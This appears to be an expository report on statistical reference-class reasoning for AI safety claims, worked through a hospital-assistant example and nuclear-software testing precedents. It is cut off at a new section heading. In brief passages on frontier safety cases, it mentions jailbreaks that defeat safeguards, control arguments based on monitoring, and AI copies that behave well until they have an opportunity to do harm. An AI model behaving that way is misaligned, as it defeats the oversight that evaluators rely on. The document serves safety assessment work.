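# Reference-class reasoning for safety claims about AI systems in untested deployment settings

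## What a developer must show before a first deployment

Reference-class reasoning means judging a new case by how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Insurers price a new driver's policy this way, and surgeons use it to tell patients how often an operation goes wrong. AI developers face the same task before they deploy an existing system in a new setting. They want to predict how often it will fail there from records of how often it failed elsewhere, and a customer or regulator has to decide whether to believe them.

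A developer can estimate the failure rate of a new deployment in two main ways. It can apply the failure frequency from similar deployments, or it can start from a belief about the rate and revise it as evidence comes in. Either way, someone has to decide which past deployments are similar enough to count as evidence about the new one.

### Claims, cases and settings

A safety claim states that a system's failure rate in a named setting is below a specific limit, at a stated confidence level. A failure is an outcome the claim says will be rare, such as a collision, a leaked file or a wrong entry in a medical record. For example, a developer might claim that an assistant will have fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 tasks at a particular hospital, at 95% confidence. "The assistant is safe" doesn't qualify as a safety claim because a reviewer can't check it.

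A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a system. The evidence consists of test results, field data and the like. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. When a developer has data only from other settings, the evidence may be indisputable and the claim clear, but the argument connecting them is hard to justify.

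Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant, argued that the plant met it. Offshore oil and gas took up the method after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking and that industries have adopted it largely on face validity. Safety cases can also decay into paperwork, a danger that became widely known through the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

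Habli and colleagues use a definition from UK Defence Standard 00-56 that requires a system to be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The definition specifies the environment because a system's failure rate depends on where it is used. The same ladder that never slips on a level floor may slip on gravel.

For an AI system, the deployment setting is the users, tasks, tools and conditions that the system meets in use, together with how often each occurs. The "how often" is easy to overlook. In mathematical terms a setting is a probability distribution over situations. Suppose that situations of kind $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of all tasks, and that the system fails in a share $f_i$ of them. The failure rate of the whole setting is then

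$$r = \sum_i p_i f_i .$$

Engineers call the list of shares $p_i$ the operating profile. Two settings with the same kinds of situation can still differ in $r$ because their profiles differ.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about the ledger and posts payments in two accounting offices. In both, it fails on 1 question in 10,000 and on 5 payments in 1,000. In the first office, 95% of tasks are questions, so 10,000 tasks bring about 1 failure on questions and 2.5 on payments, or roughly 0.35 failures per 1,000 tasks. In the second office, only 60% are questions, so 10,000 tasks bring 0.6 failures on questions and 20 on payments, or about 2.1 per 1,000. A claim of fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 tasks is therefore true of the first office but false of the second, even though both give the assistant the same kinds of task.

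The sum also relies on the unstated assumption that a payment is equally hard to post in both offices. If the second office keeps messier books, the $f_i$ change as well as the $p_i$.

A setting is untested if there is no record yet of how the system behaves there. The new site may have familiar tasks in a familiar mix, and be untested only because nobody has run the system there. It may have a different mix, as in the accounting offices. Or it may involve a tool or a type of user that is new to the system, in which case there is no data for some of the $f_i$. A trial at the new site helps, but if the tasks are hand-picked and a supervisor is watching, the trial has its own operating profile, and ordinary use afterwards may still be untested.

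### How work on frontier AI treats the setting

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how to write a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it to a specific setting. The estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period for which the system operates there, must be below a threshold. The paper gives 0.1% as an example, which covers everything the system does in that window. A limit of 1 failure per 1,000 tasks is also 0.1%, but it is far weaker because it applies to each task. An assistant that does 200 tasks a day at that rate fails about every five days. Such a limit can make sense only for failures that people can find and repair.

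The procedure in Clymer and colleagues (2024) starts with the setting. Before turning to the system's behaviour, developers describe the system and where it will operate, list the outcomes they must rule out, and then justify their assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the model or that companies permitted to retrain it will keep to the terms of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also ties the argument to a setting by defining deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks.

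How much the setting matters depends on the type of argument. In what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and so need not know much about the particular one. A control argument relies on restrictions around the system, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but infers from its good behaviour under evaluation that it will keep behaving well. This inference resembles reasoning from a record in other deployments, and the two obstacles that Clymer and colleagues raise against it also apply to that reasoning.

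One obstacle is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of evaluation and those of deployment. Users may together put far more effort into jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) than the evaluators did, or a system may run for months when its tests lasted hours. The other obstacle is black swans, catastrophic failures on inputs so rare that no evaluation samples them. Deployment usually involves many more inputs than testing, so it may well include some of them.

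Clymer and colleagues propose staged deployment, in which the developer widens the scope of use in small steps so that no single step brings an extreme shift in conditions. The developer can then notice a rising failure rate early. They acknowledge that this only works for failures that occur independently of each other. Failures with a common cause can happen together and without warning, as when several copies of a system behave well until they have an opportunity to do harm.

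Safety engineers have objected to the way this literature developed. Habli and colleagues say that work on frontier safety cases examines what a model is capable of in isolation from any specific deployment environment. This is a fair criticism of inability arguments, which are designed to cover every setting at once, but less fair to the definition in Clymer and colleagues, which includes the setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier developers build the safety argument too late: they finish a model, test it, find nothing wrong and call it safe to deploy. In older industries, a safety case grows with the system from design to decommissioning. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the absence of crashes in tests is one piece of evidence among many. If they are right, a record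 of few failures in other deployments, however long, could never be enough for a safety case by itself. It could still support one claim within the case, but their criticism doesn't settle what that would require.

Lee and colleagues try to rebuild the safety case for AI by sorting claims, arguments and evidence into types and supplying templates for combining them. Their reasons for finding the classical form inadequate also affect how developers can use past records. Developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training, and some only in use. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so reviewers instead compare the system with an earlier one or with human workers. Companies often build products on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. These updates cause the most trouble for anyone who counts failures, because a record collected before an update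 describes, strictly speaking, a different system.

Even describing the setting can be hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats the scope and context of use as an unsolved part of risk management for general-purpose models. Developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and what a model can do varies with its prompts, its tools and the software around it. A developer can write the operating profile only if they can list the situations in advance.

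Companies have begun to adopt the vocabulary of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to outside customers. Both reviews come before the model enters a setting where it has no record.

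### Frequencies and probabilities

The simplest summary of a record is the relative frequency of failure, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks. An assistant that failed 3 times in 1,500 tasks has a relative frequency of 2 per 1,000. This figure describes past tasks. Using it to judge a new case requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases whose failure frequency is applied to the new one. The class might be every task the assistant has done, only last month's tasks, or only tasks for customers in the same trade.

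A relative frequency in a sample is not itself a probability, and statisticians have long disagreed about what a probability is. On the frequentist reading, it is the frequency an outcome would have in a long run of repetitions. The true failure rate is then a fixed but unknown number, and "95% confidence" means that the procedure used to set an upper limit would, over many fresh samples, give a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. On this reading, a developer can limit the failure rate in the settings that supplied the sample. Applying that limit to a new setting requires the further premise that tasks there fail no more often.

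In the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief. An assessor begins with a prior, the probabilities she assigns to the possible failure rates before she looks at the evidence. She then multiplies the probability of each rate by the probability of the evidence given that rate, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives her the posterior, her probabilities after taking the evidence into account. Suppose she thinks a system fails either once in 100 tasks or once in 10,000, and finds the two equally likely. She then sees it complete 100 tasks without a failure. That outcome has a probability of about 37% at the higher rate and about 99% at the lower. Her posterior is therefore 27% for the higher rate and 73% for the lower, a modest shift from 50% each.

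For a Bayesian, "95% confidence" in a safety claim means that the posterior probability of the failure rate being below the limit is at least 95%. A developer can therefore state a probability for the failure rate in a new setting before the first task there, but that probability depends on the prior and on how closely the assessor thinks the new setting is related to the old ones.

### The hospital example

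We can compare the methods using an invented case. A developer has built an AI assistant for office and clinical administration, and wants to deploy it at a hospital where it will be able to change patient records. The hospital wants to use the assistant but has contributed no data, so the setting is untested. The developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the assistant will cause fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 tasks there.

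A failure is a task that ends in an error a reviewer judges harmful. To keep the example simple, we assume that reviewers applied the same standard everywhere and missed nothing, and that every deployment ran the same version of the assistant. Real records rarely meet any of these conditions.

The developer can draw on three records:

| Class | Deployments included | Failures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
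| A | All deployments | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| B | Hospitals | 8 | 20,000 |
| C | Hospitals where the assistant can change records | 0 | 600 |

The classes are nested. The 600 tasks in class C are among the 20,000 in class B, and those are among the million in class A. The new hospital fits the description of all three classes, so the developer could cite any of them, though they do not all support the same conclusion. The question is whether any of these records, alone or together, justifies the developer's claim about a hospital where the assistant has not yet done any tasks.

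## The argument from frequencies in similar deployments

One way to support the claim about the new hospital is to point to hospitals where the assistant already works. It has rarely failed there, and the new hospital is one more of the same kind, so it should rarely fail at the new one either. The full argument has six steps:

1. The recorded tasks are a fair sample of the tasks in some class of deployments.
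2. The tasks fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely.
3. Reviewers detected every failure in the record.
4. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate in the class is below a certain bound.
5. The new setting belongs to the class.
6. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate in the new setting is below the same bound.

If the first three premises are true, step 4 follows from standard statistics. The move to step 6 is a direct inference, from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member of it, and it needs its own justification.

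### The bound from a record without failures

The assistant completed 600 tasks without a failure in hospitals where it can change records, but its failure rate there may still be well above zero. If it fails each task independently with probability $q$, the chance of no failures in $N$ tasks is $(1-q)^N$. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 600 tasks is about 55%, so the clean record is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

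A statistician therefore looks for the rate at which a clean record would be surprising. For a confidence level $c$, the upper bound on the failure rate is the $q$ that solves

$$(1-q)^N = 1-c .$$

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive this equation from a hypothesis test. The bound is the highest failure rate that the test does not reject. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate equals the bound would produce a failure-free record only 5% of the time, and a worse system would produce one even less often.

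Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-q) = \ln(1-c)$. When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{1-c} .$$

Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0 and that of 100 is about 4.6, the bound is about $3/N$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/N$ at 99%. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many tasks.

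The assistant made no mistakes in the 600 tasks, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5 per 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 per 1,000, the developer would need a failure-free record about five times as long.

The same method works for a record that contains failures. Across all hospitals, the assistant failed 8 times in 20,000 tasks. If its true rate were 0.72 per 1,000, it would fail 8 times or fewer only 5% of the time, so 0.72 per 1,000 is the 95% upper bound. This record is enough to support the developer's claim if the rest of the argument holds. Choosing which of the two records to use is a separate problem.

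### What the 95% describes

The calculation behind a "95% confidence" claim uses only the probability of a record with no failures at a given failure rate, so it doesn't give a 95% chance that the claim is true. Even specialists read it that way. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a 95% level as an assessment that there is a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement.

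Suppose a regulator accepts a claim of fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 tasks whenever a system completes 2,995 tasks without failing, the exact minimum for 95% confidence. A thousand developers each submit a system that fails 1.2 times per 1,000 tasks, slightly too often. About 27 of these systems will pass by luck, and all 27 claims will be false. If the thousand systems instead fail only once per 10,000 tasks, about 740 will pass the same test at the same confidence level, and all 740 claims will be true.

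The 95% figure means only that an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing this procedure. To say how likely a system that passed is to be acceptable, the regulator must also know how common unacceptable systems are among those submitted, which is the kind of information a prior supplies.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer doesn't keep testing new versions until one passes. Bishop and Povyakalo note that in nuclear protection, engineers who see a failure must correct the software and restart the test. Each restart gives a bad system another chance to pass. If a developer submits ten successive versions, each with a failure rate just above the limit, the probability that at least one passes is about 40%. A reviewer who sees only the final clean record can't tell that this has happened.

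### Testing a reactor's protection system

Engineers can sometimes satisfy the premises almost completely. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the standard sets five conditions for drawing a bound from tests of a system that operates only on demand. The tests must have the same distribution as the demands in actual operation and be independent with respect to the cause of a failure. There must be an adequate way to detect failures. More than 100 tests must be run, and none may fail.

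A reactor's protection system suits these conditions unusually well. It returns to the same initial state after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. Failures are also easy to detect, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the computerised primary protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. By the formula above, 5,000 tests without a failure give slightly over 99% confidence in that claim.

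The station needed far more than this. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) puts the requirement for its protection system at 1 failure in 10 million demands. A secondary protection system that did not use computers may explain the gap. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister's answer that the station would have one. If two systems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities, so neither needs to meet the full requirement alone.

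Even a modest reliability claim can take months of work to support. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes a test at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear stations, that supported a failure probability below 1 in 100. Such a claim requires only 459 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but the engineers spent three to six months specifying the tests and about six more running and analysing them, at a cost of £50,000 to £70,000.

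In these cases the engineers knew which plant the system would run in and built the tests to resemble it, so they didn't need to argue from other plants. But the developer of the hospital assistant has a record from other hospitals, which covers whatever tasks those hospitals happened to ask for.

### Records from ordinary use

IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for software that an engineer wants to reuse based on its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood report that, according to assessors, many system developers would like to "put in the numbers" from their logs and get a reliability level from a formula. They argue that this generally won't work because ordinary use doesn't meet the conditions that make the formula valid.

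A record from ordinary use may be a biased sample, even of the deployments it came from. A hospital that had trouble with the assistant may have stopped using it after a few dozen tasks, while satisfied hospitals contributed thousands. Hospitals that agree to share their logs may also supervise the assistant more closely than others do. Both effects would make the recorded failure rate lower than the rate in the reference class.

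Independence fails in less obvious ways. Ladkin and Littlewood consider an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. Its behavior at any moment can depend on everything that has happened since start-up, so an independent trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and 100 million hours may contain relatively few such runs. An AI assistant that keeps notes from one task to the next has the same problem. Suppose the 600 hospital tasks covered 60 patients, ten tasks each, and an error in a patient's notes would spoil all ten. The record then contains 60 trials, and the 95% bound rises from 5 failures per 1,000 to about 49.

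The bound rises again if reviewers miss failures. If they catch only half, a clean record of 600 tasks limits the rate of failures they would catch to 5 per 1,000, so the total rate could be as high as 10 per 1,000. If nobody knows what share they catch, the record puts no bound on the total rate.

The new setting may still differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, gives an invented but realistic example. A company's 100 industrial temperature sensors have run for a total of over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. This supports a claim, at 99% confidence, of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 hours. The company then sells the sensor, with some newer chips, to a plant that regularly runs very hot. The old plants reached such temperatures only occasionally and shut down afterwards, which restarted the sensor. In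 the new plant the sensor runs without restarting, so error reports from the chips fill its memory and it stops working about every two weeks, whereas the claim allowed one failure in roughly eleven years.

The standard permits such an argument if the two uses are "sufficiently similar", and the assessor in the example had judged that they were. Ladkin and Littlewood would instead require the distribution of inputs in the new use to be identical to the distribution in the record. They point out that a particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. If that combination never appears in the record but occasionally appears in the new setting, the software will fail there every time it does. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating such systems, calls the conditions "all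 but inapplicable" for most software, but it opposes relaxing them at all because software behaviour is discontinuous and a slight change in the operating profile can change it a great deal.

This is too strict for a claim that tolerates some failures. If an unfamiliar input makes up 1 task in 100,000, it can add at most 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, even if the system fails every time. That would disprove a claim of 1 failure in 100 million but hardly affect a claim of 1 in 1,000. Discontinuity is a good reason to distrust an argument that a new input is *like* an old one. A developer can still argue that new inputs will be rare, but to do so they need to know what people in the new setting will ask the system to do.

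### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, the required record is too long to collect. Critical equipment on civil aircraft must have fewer than 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this requirement is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

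In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly measure the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Their main example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

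They then examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times.

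The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. In more reliable programs, coincident failures would be too rare to observe but could still be common enough to violate the reliability requirement.

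The argument depends on how fast engineers can test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. Computers have also become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, so doubts about whether the simulation and the failure detector can be trusted had become more important. They also said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

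A developer could easily run an AI assistant through 3,000 tasks, or even 3 million, so Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't threaten the hospital claim, but it is a serious obstacle to claims about catastrophes. The 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues give as an example covers a whole deployment window, so each window counts as one trial. A developer who relied on counting would therefore need about 3,000 comparable windows without a catastrophe.

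### From the class to one hospital

Suppose the first three premises are true and the failure rate across all hospitals is below 0.72 per 1,000. The new hospital belongs to that class, but it doesn't follow that its own rate is below 0.72 per 1,000.

The rate for the class is an average. If the 20,000 tasks came from 20 hospitals with 1,000 tasks each, and all 8 failures happened at one of them, the overall frequency would be 0.4 per 1,000, but the frequency would be 8 per 1,000 at that hospital and zero at the other 19. The developer wants to make a claim about the new hospital, but can't tell from the average which kind it is.

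The objection would be weaker if the new hospital were a random draw from the class. But hospitals have reasons for becoming customers. The new one may want the assistant because its records are disorganized, which would also make the assistant's work harder.

Philosophers of probability call this the problem of the single case. It is especially hard for finite frequentism, which defines a probability as the relative frequency in some finite class of actual cases. On that view, the assistant has no failure rate at the new hospital because it has done no tasks there, and after its first task the rate will be either 0% or 100%. Alan Hájek collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997. The sequel, *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, argues against the usual fallback, which defines probability as the frequency that *would* emerge in an infinite series of cases.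 This fallback at least gives the new hospital a failure rate, but the series is hypothetical and does not include records from other hospitals.

A statistician seems able to calculate a bound on the class by treating frequencies as a useful idealisation, without a theory of what probability is. But the developer still needs a reason to think that the new hospital resembles the class, and there are three main ways to supply one.

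**A developer can treat the new hospital as a draw from a population of hospitals.** The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work uses a similar idea for software, interpreting the probability that a component is imperfect as the proportion of imperfect components among those of similar size and function that engineers developed by the same methods. When the idea is applied to settings, each hospital is a single trial. Suppose the developer knew that the assistant's failure rate was below the limit at all 20 hospitals in a random sample. The zero-failure formula, with $N = 20$, would then give 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of hospitals in the population exceed the limit. Lowering that figure to 5% would require 59 hospitals, with about 3,000 clean tasks at each to support the claim that its failure rate is below the limit.

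This inference is legitimate, but it supports a different claim, that the assistant will be safe enough in most hospitals. That may satisfy a regulator who approves the assistant for hundreds of them. The new hospital wants to know whether the assistant will be safe enough there, so the developer must still argue that this hospital is typical of the population.

If the failure rate is the same in every setting, a bound on the class is also a bound on the new hospital, however that hospital was chosen. This assumption is partly testable. Eight failures all at one hospital out of 20 would refute it, since the chance of this under equal rates is less than 1 in a billion. Eight failures spread over eight hospitals would be compatible with equal rates but would not establish them. Even a hospital where the assistant fails twice per 1,000 tasks, double the claimed limit, has about a 1 in 7 chance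 of seeing no failures in its first 1,000.

Some evidence also counts against equal rates as a general rule. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers couldn't describe the differences between two environments well enough to predict reliability in one from tests in the other. Equal rates are more plausible for a single narrow kind of task than for everything a hospital does.

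The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have turned out worse if the claim were false. If a system completes $N$ tasks without a failure, the severity of the test of "the failure rate is below $q$" is the probability that at least one failure would have occurred if the rate were $q$, which is $1-(1-q)^N$. After 600 tasks without a failure, the claim of fewer than 5 failures per 1,000 passes with a severity of 95%, while the claim of fewer than 1 per 1,000 passes with only 45%.

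These numbers match those from the confidence calculation, but the question behind them is about this particular record, and a developer can also ask it about the new setting. Suppose the new hospital wants the assistant to use a drug-ordering tool that no other hospital has connected to it. The existing record would look the same whether the assistant handles that tool well or badly, so it doesn't test how the assistant will perform with the tool, and neither would another million tasks without it. The records for Ladkin's sensor had a similar weakness. The old plants shut down after every episode of extreme heat, so their records could not have revealed a fault that appeared only after several episodes in a row.

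Severity helps identify which differences between settings the record has tested and which it hasn't, so that the developer can test the rest directly, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for the new setting. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who ran such a test on software whose developer had assured them that it didn't depend on satellite positioning (GPS) signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Its record with GPS available could not have shown this, however long it had run. But someone had to suspect GPS to run the test, and a developer who has never worked in the new setting may not know what to suspect.

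## How the choice of similar deployments changes the answer

The new hospital belongs to all three classes in the developer's records, and each class gives a different upper bound on the failure rate there. The table gives rates per 10,000 tasks, so the developer's limit of 1 failure per 1,000 becomes 10 per 10,000.

| Class | Failures | Tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Bound below 10? |
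|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all deployments | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| B: hospitals | 8 | 20,000 | 4 | 7.2 | Yes |
| C: hospitals where the assistant can change records | 0 | 600 | 0 | 50 | No |

Classes A and B support the developer's claim, but Class C doesn't, even though it is the closest match to the new hospital and the assistant has never failed in it.

The bound rises from A to B because the observed failure rate quadruples, which suggests that hospital work is harder for the assistant than its other work. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases, though they are more like the new one. The bound rises from B to C because the sample shrinks from 20,000 tasks to 600. If the assistant had completed 20,000 tasks in class C without a failure, the bound there would be 1.5.

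### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. Someone who wants to know whether the man will live to sixty-one may find one survival rate for Englishmen of fifty and another for people with consumption. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named this the problem of the reference class.

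Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state it formally. Suppose a case $e$ belongs to two classes, $S_1$ and $S_2$. An assessor can measure how often an outcome $F$ occurs in each class but can't measure the probability of $F$ for $e$ alone. The problem arises when

$$\Pr[F \mid S_1] \neq \Pr[F \mid S_2],$$

because direct inference then gives $e$ two different probabilities. Their definition covers only classes that overlap without either containing the other. The hospital classes are nested, which looks easier because one of them is the narrowest, but the narrowest class also has the least data. Bayesians don't escape the problem either, as Hájek has argued.

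The narrowest possible reference class has only one member. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers at New York's JFK airport caught in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The first court multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, in effect using a class that contained only Shonubi. That judgment was overturned because the law required "specific evidence". A later analysis used 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but it could equally have used all smugglers at the airport, or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to the class of toll collectors there too.

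### Narrow classes and homogeneous classes

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, because a narrower class takes account of more of what the assessor knows. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, shows that a policy of preferring the more specific class gives the most accurate probabilities when the assessor knows the relevant frequencies exactly. This holds for every proper scoring rule, which is any way of grading forecasts where a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

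The developer doesn't know the exact frequency in class C, so the answer depends on what "reliable" means. If 600 tasks are enough, the developer must use C and the claim fails; otherwise, the developer uses B and the claim succeeds. According to Buchholz, Hájek considers the word too vague for any sample size to define it. Buchholz partly disagrees and treats information as reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions, but this doesn't tell the developer whether 600 tasks are enough.

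The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no statistically relevant property divides it further, and a property is statistically relevant if taking it into account changes the probability of the outcome. The assessor starts with a broad class and splits it by every property known to be relevant, but by no others, since needless splits leave fewer cases in each class.

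The developer can test whether a property is relevant. Hospitals account for 2% of all tasks but 8 of the 100 failures. If working in a hospital made no difference, the chance of at least 8 failures there would be about 1 in 1,000, so this property is relevant and class A is too broad. Hospitals where the assistant can change records account for 3% of hospital tasks and none of the 8 hospital failures. If this access made no difference, the chance of seeing no failures there would be 78%. The data therefore give no reason to split class B, and the developer would use it under Salmon's rule.

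But the data would probably look much the same if access mattered a good deal. Even if access made failures five times as common, there would be a 32% chance that all 8 would occur at the other hospitals. Salmon distinguished classes that are homogeneous as far as anyone knows from classes that are objectively homogeneous, and Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify objective homogeneity with finite data. The developer also knows, without counting failures, that a clinician can ignore a wrong answer on a screen but a wrong entry stays in the patient's record. This is a good reason to treat access as relevant and use class C, whatever the test shows.

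### Precision against narrowness

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who worked on direct inference, noticed that a strict preference for narrow classes would rule out every useful inference. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, and all the assessor knows about its frequency is that it is either 0 or 1. Kyburg's remedy, as described in Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, is to state what is known about each class's frequency as an interval. A narrower class doesn't override a broader one if its interval contains the broader class's interval. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all that is known about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%. Because 25% falls within that range, an assessor may use it for a southern Californian.

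For the assistant, the two-sided 95% intervals are roughly 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 10,000 for class A, 1.7 to 7.9 for B and 0 to 61 for C. A's interval lies outside B's, so B overrides A. B's lies inside C's, so C doesn't override B. Under Kyburg's rule the developer would therefore use B. But if the developer states only upper bounds, every interval starts at zero and A's lies inside the other two. Neither B nor C then overrides A, so the developer would use A. The choice of evidence shouldn't depend on whether the developer reports one end of an interval or both.

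Worse, a developer can benefit from having little data on the narrow class. If one of the eight hospital failures had occurred in class C, the observed rate there would be 17 per 10,000, well above the limit. But the interval for C would be about 0.4 to 93, which still contains the interval for B, so the developer could use B. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition and those of two rivals, John Pollock and Fahiem Bacchus, are too permissive because they allow some inferences that a narrower class should defeat.

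Thorn (2017) suggests using the broad class to estimate the frequency in the narrow one. The assessor then reasons from the narrow class, but with a more precise figure. Here, the developer would reason about class C but end up with a rate near B's 4 per 10,000. Wallmann objects that Thorn's method, which considers arbitrary subsets of the broader class, leads to unreasonable probabilities, and proposes a Bayesian alternative. In the hospital example, arbitrary subsets are a poor guide to class C. Most large subsets of the 20,000 hospital tasks would have a failure rate close to the average, but class C may not, because the developer singled it out for a feature that could plausibly cause harm.

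Sometimes neither class is narrower than the other. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 attendees, only 10 of whom paid. Ten attendees are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if he is classed as an attendee, 90% as a Scout and 67% as a Canadian. But Alfred must have paid, because otherwise the nine Scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid.

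Failure records rarely fit together so neatly. Suppose that the developer had no record for class C, but knew that the assistant fails 4 times per 10,000 tasks in hospitals and 20 times per 10,000 wherever it can change records. Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion and collect data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, instead combines the two frequencies $r_1$ and $r_2$ into

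$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)} .$$

In his example, 60% of residents in south-facing apartments and 40% of residents on the third floor own a car. The formula gives a 50% probability that a resident in both groups owns one, which seems reasonable.

For rare failures, however, the formula gives about 0.008 per 10,000, which is 1/500 of the lower of the two rates. It treats 50% as neutral, so it combines two low frequencies into an even lower one. A developer could just as well reason that hospital work multiplies the ordinary rate of 1 per 10,000 by 4 and that access to records multiplies it by 20, giving 80 per 10,000. The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000. Thorn himself notes that the frequencies in two classes don't constrain the frequency in their overlap, and Reichenbach's advice is better for a safety claim.

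### Choosing a class by statistical model selection

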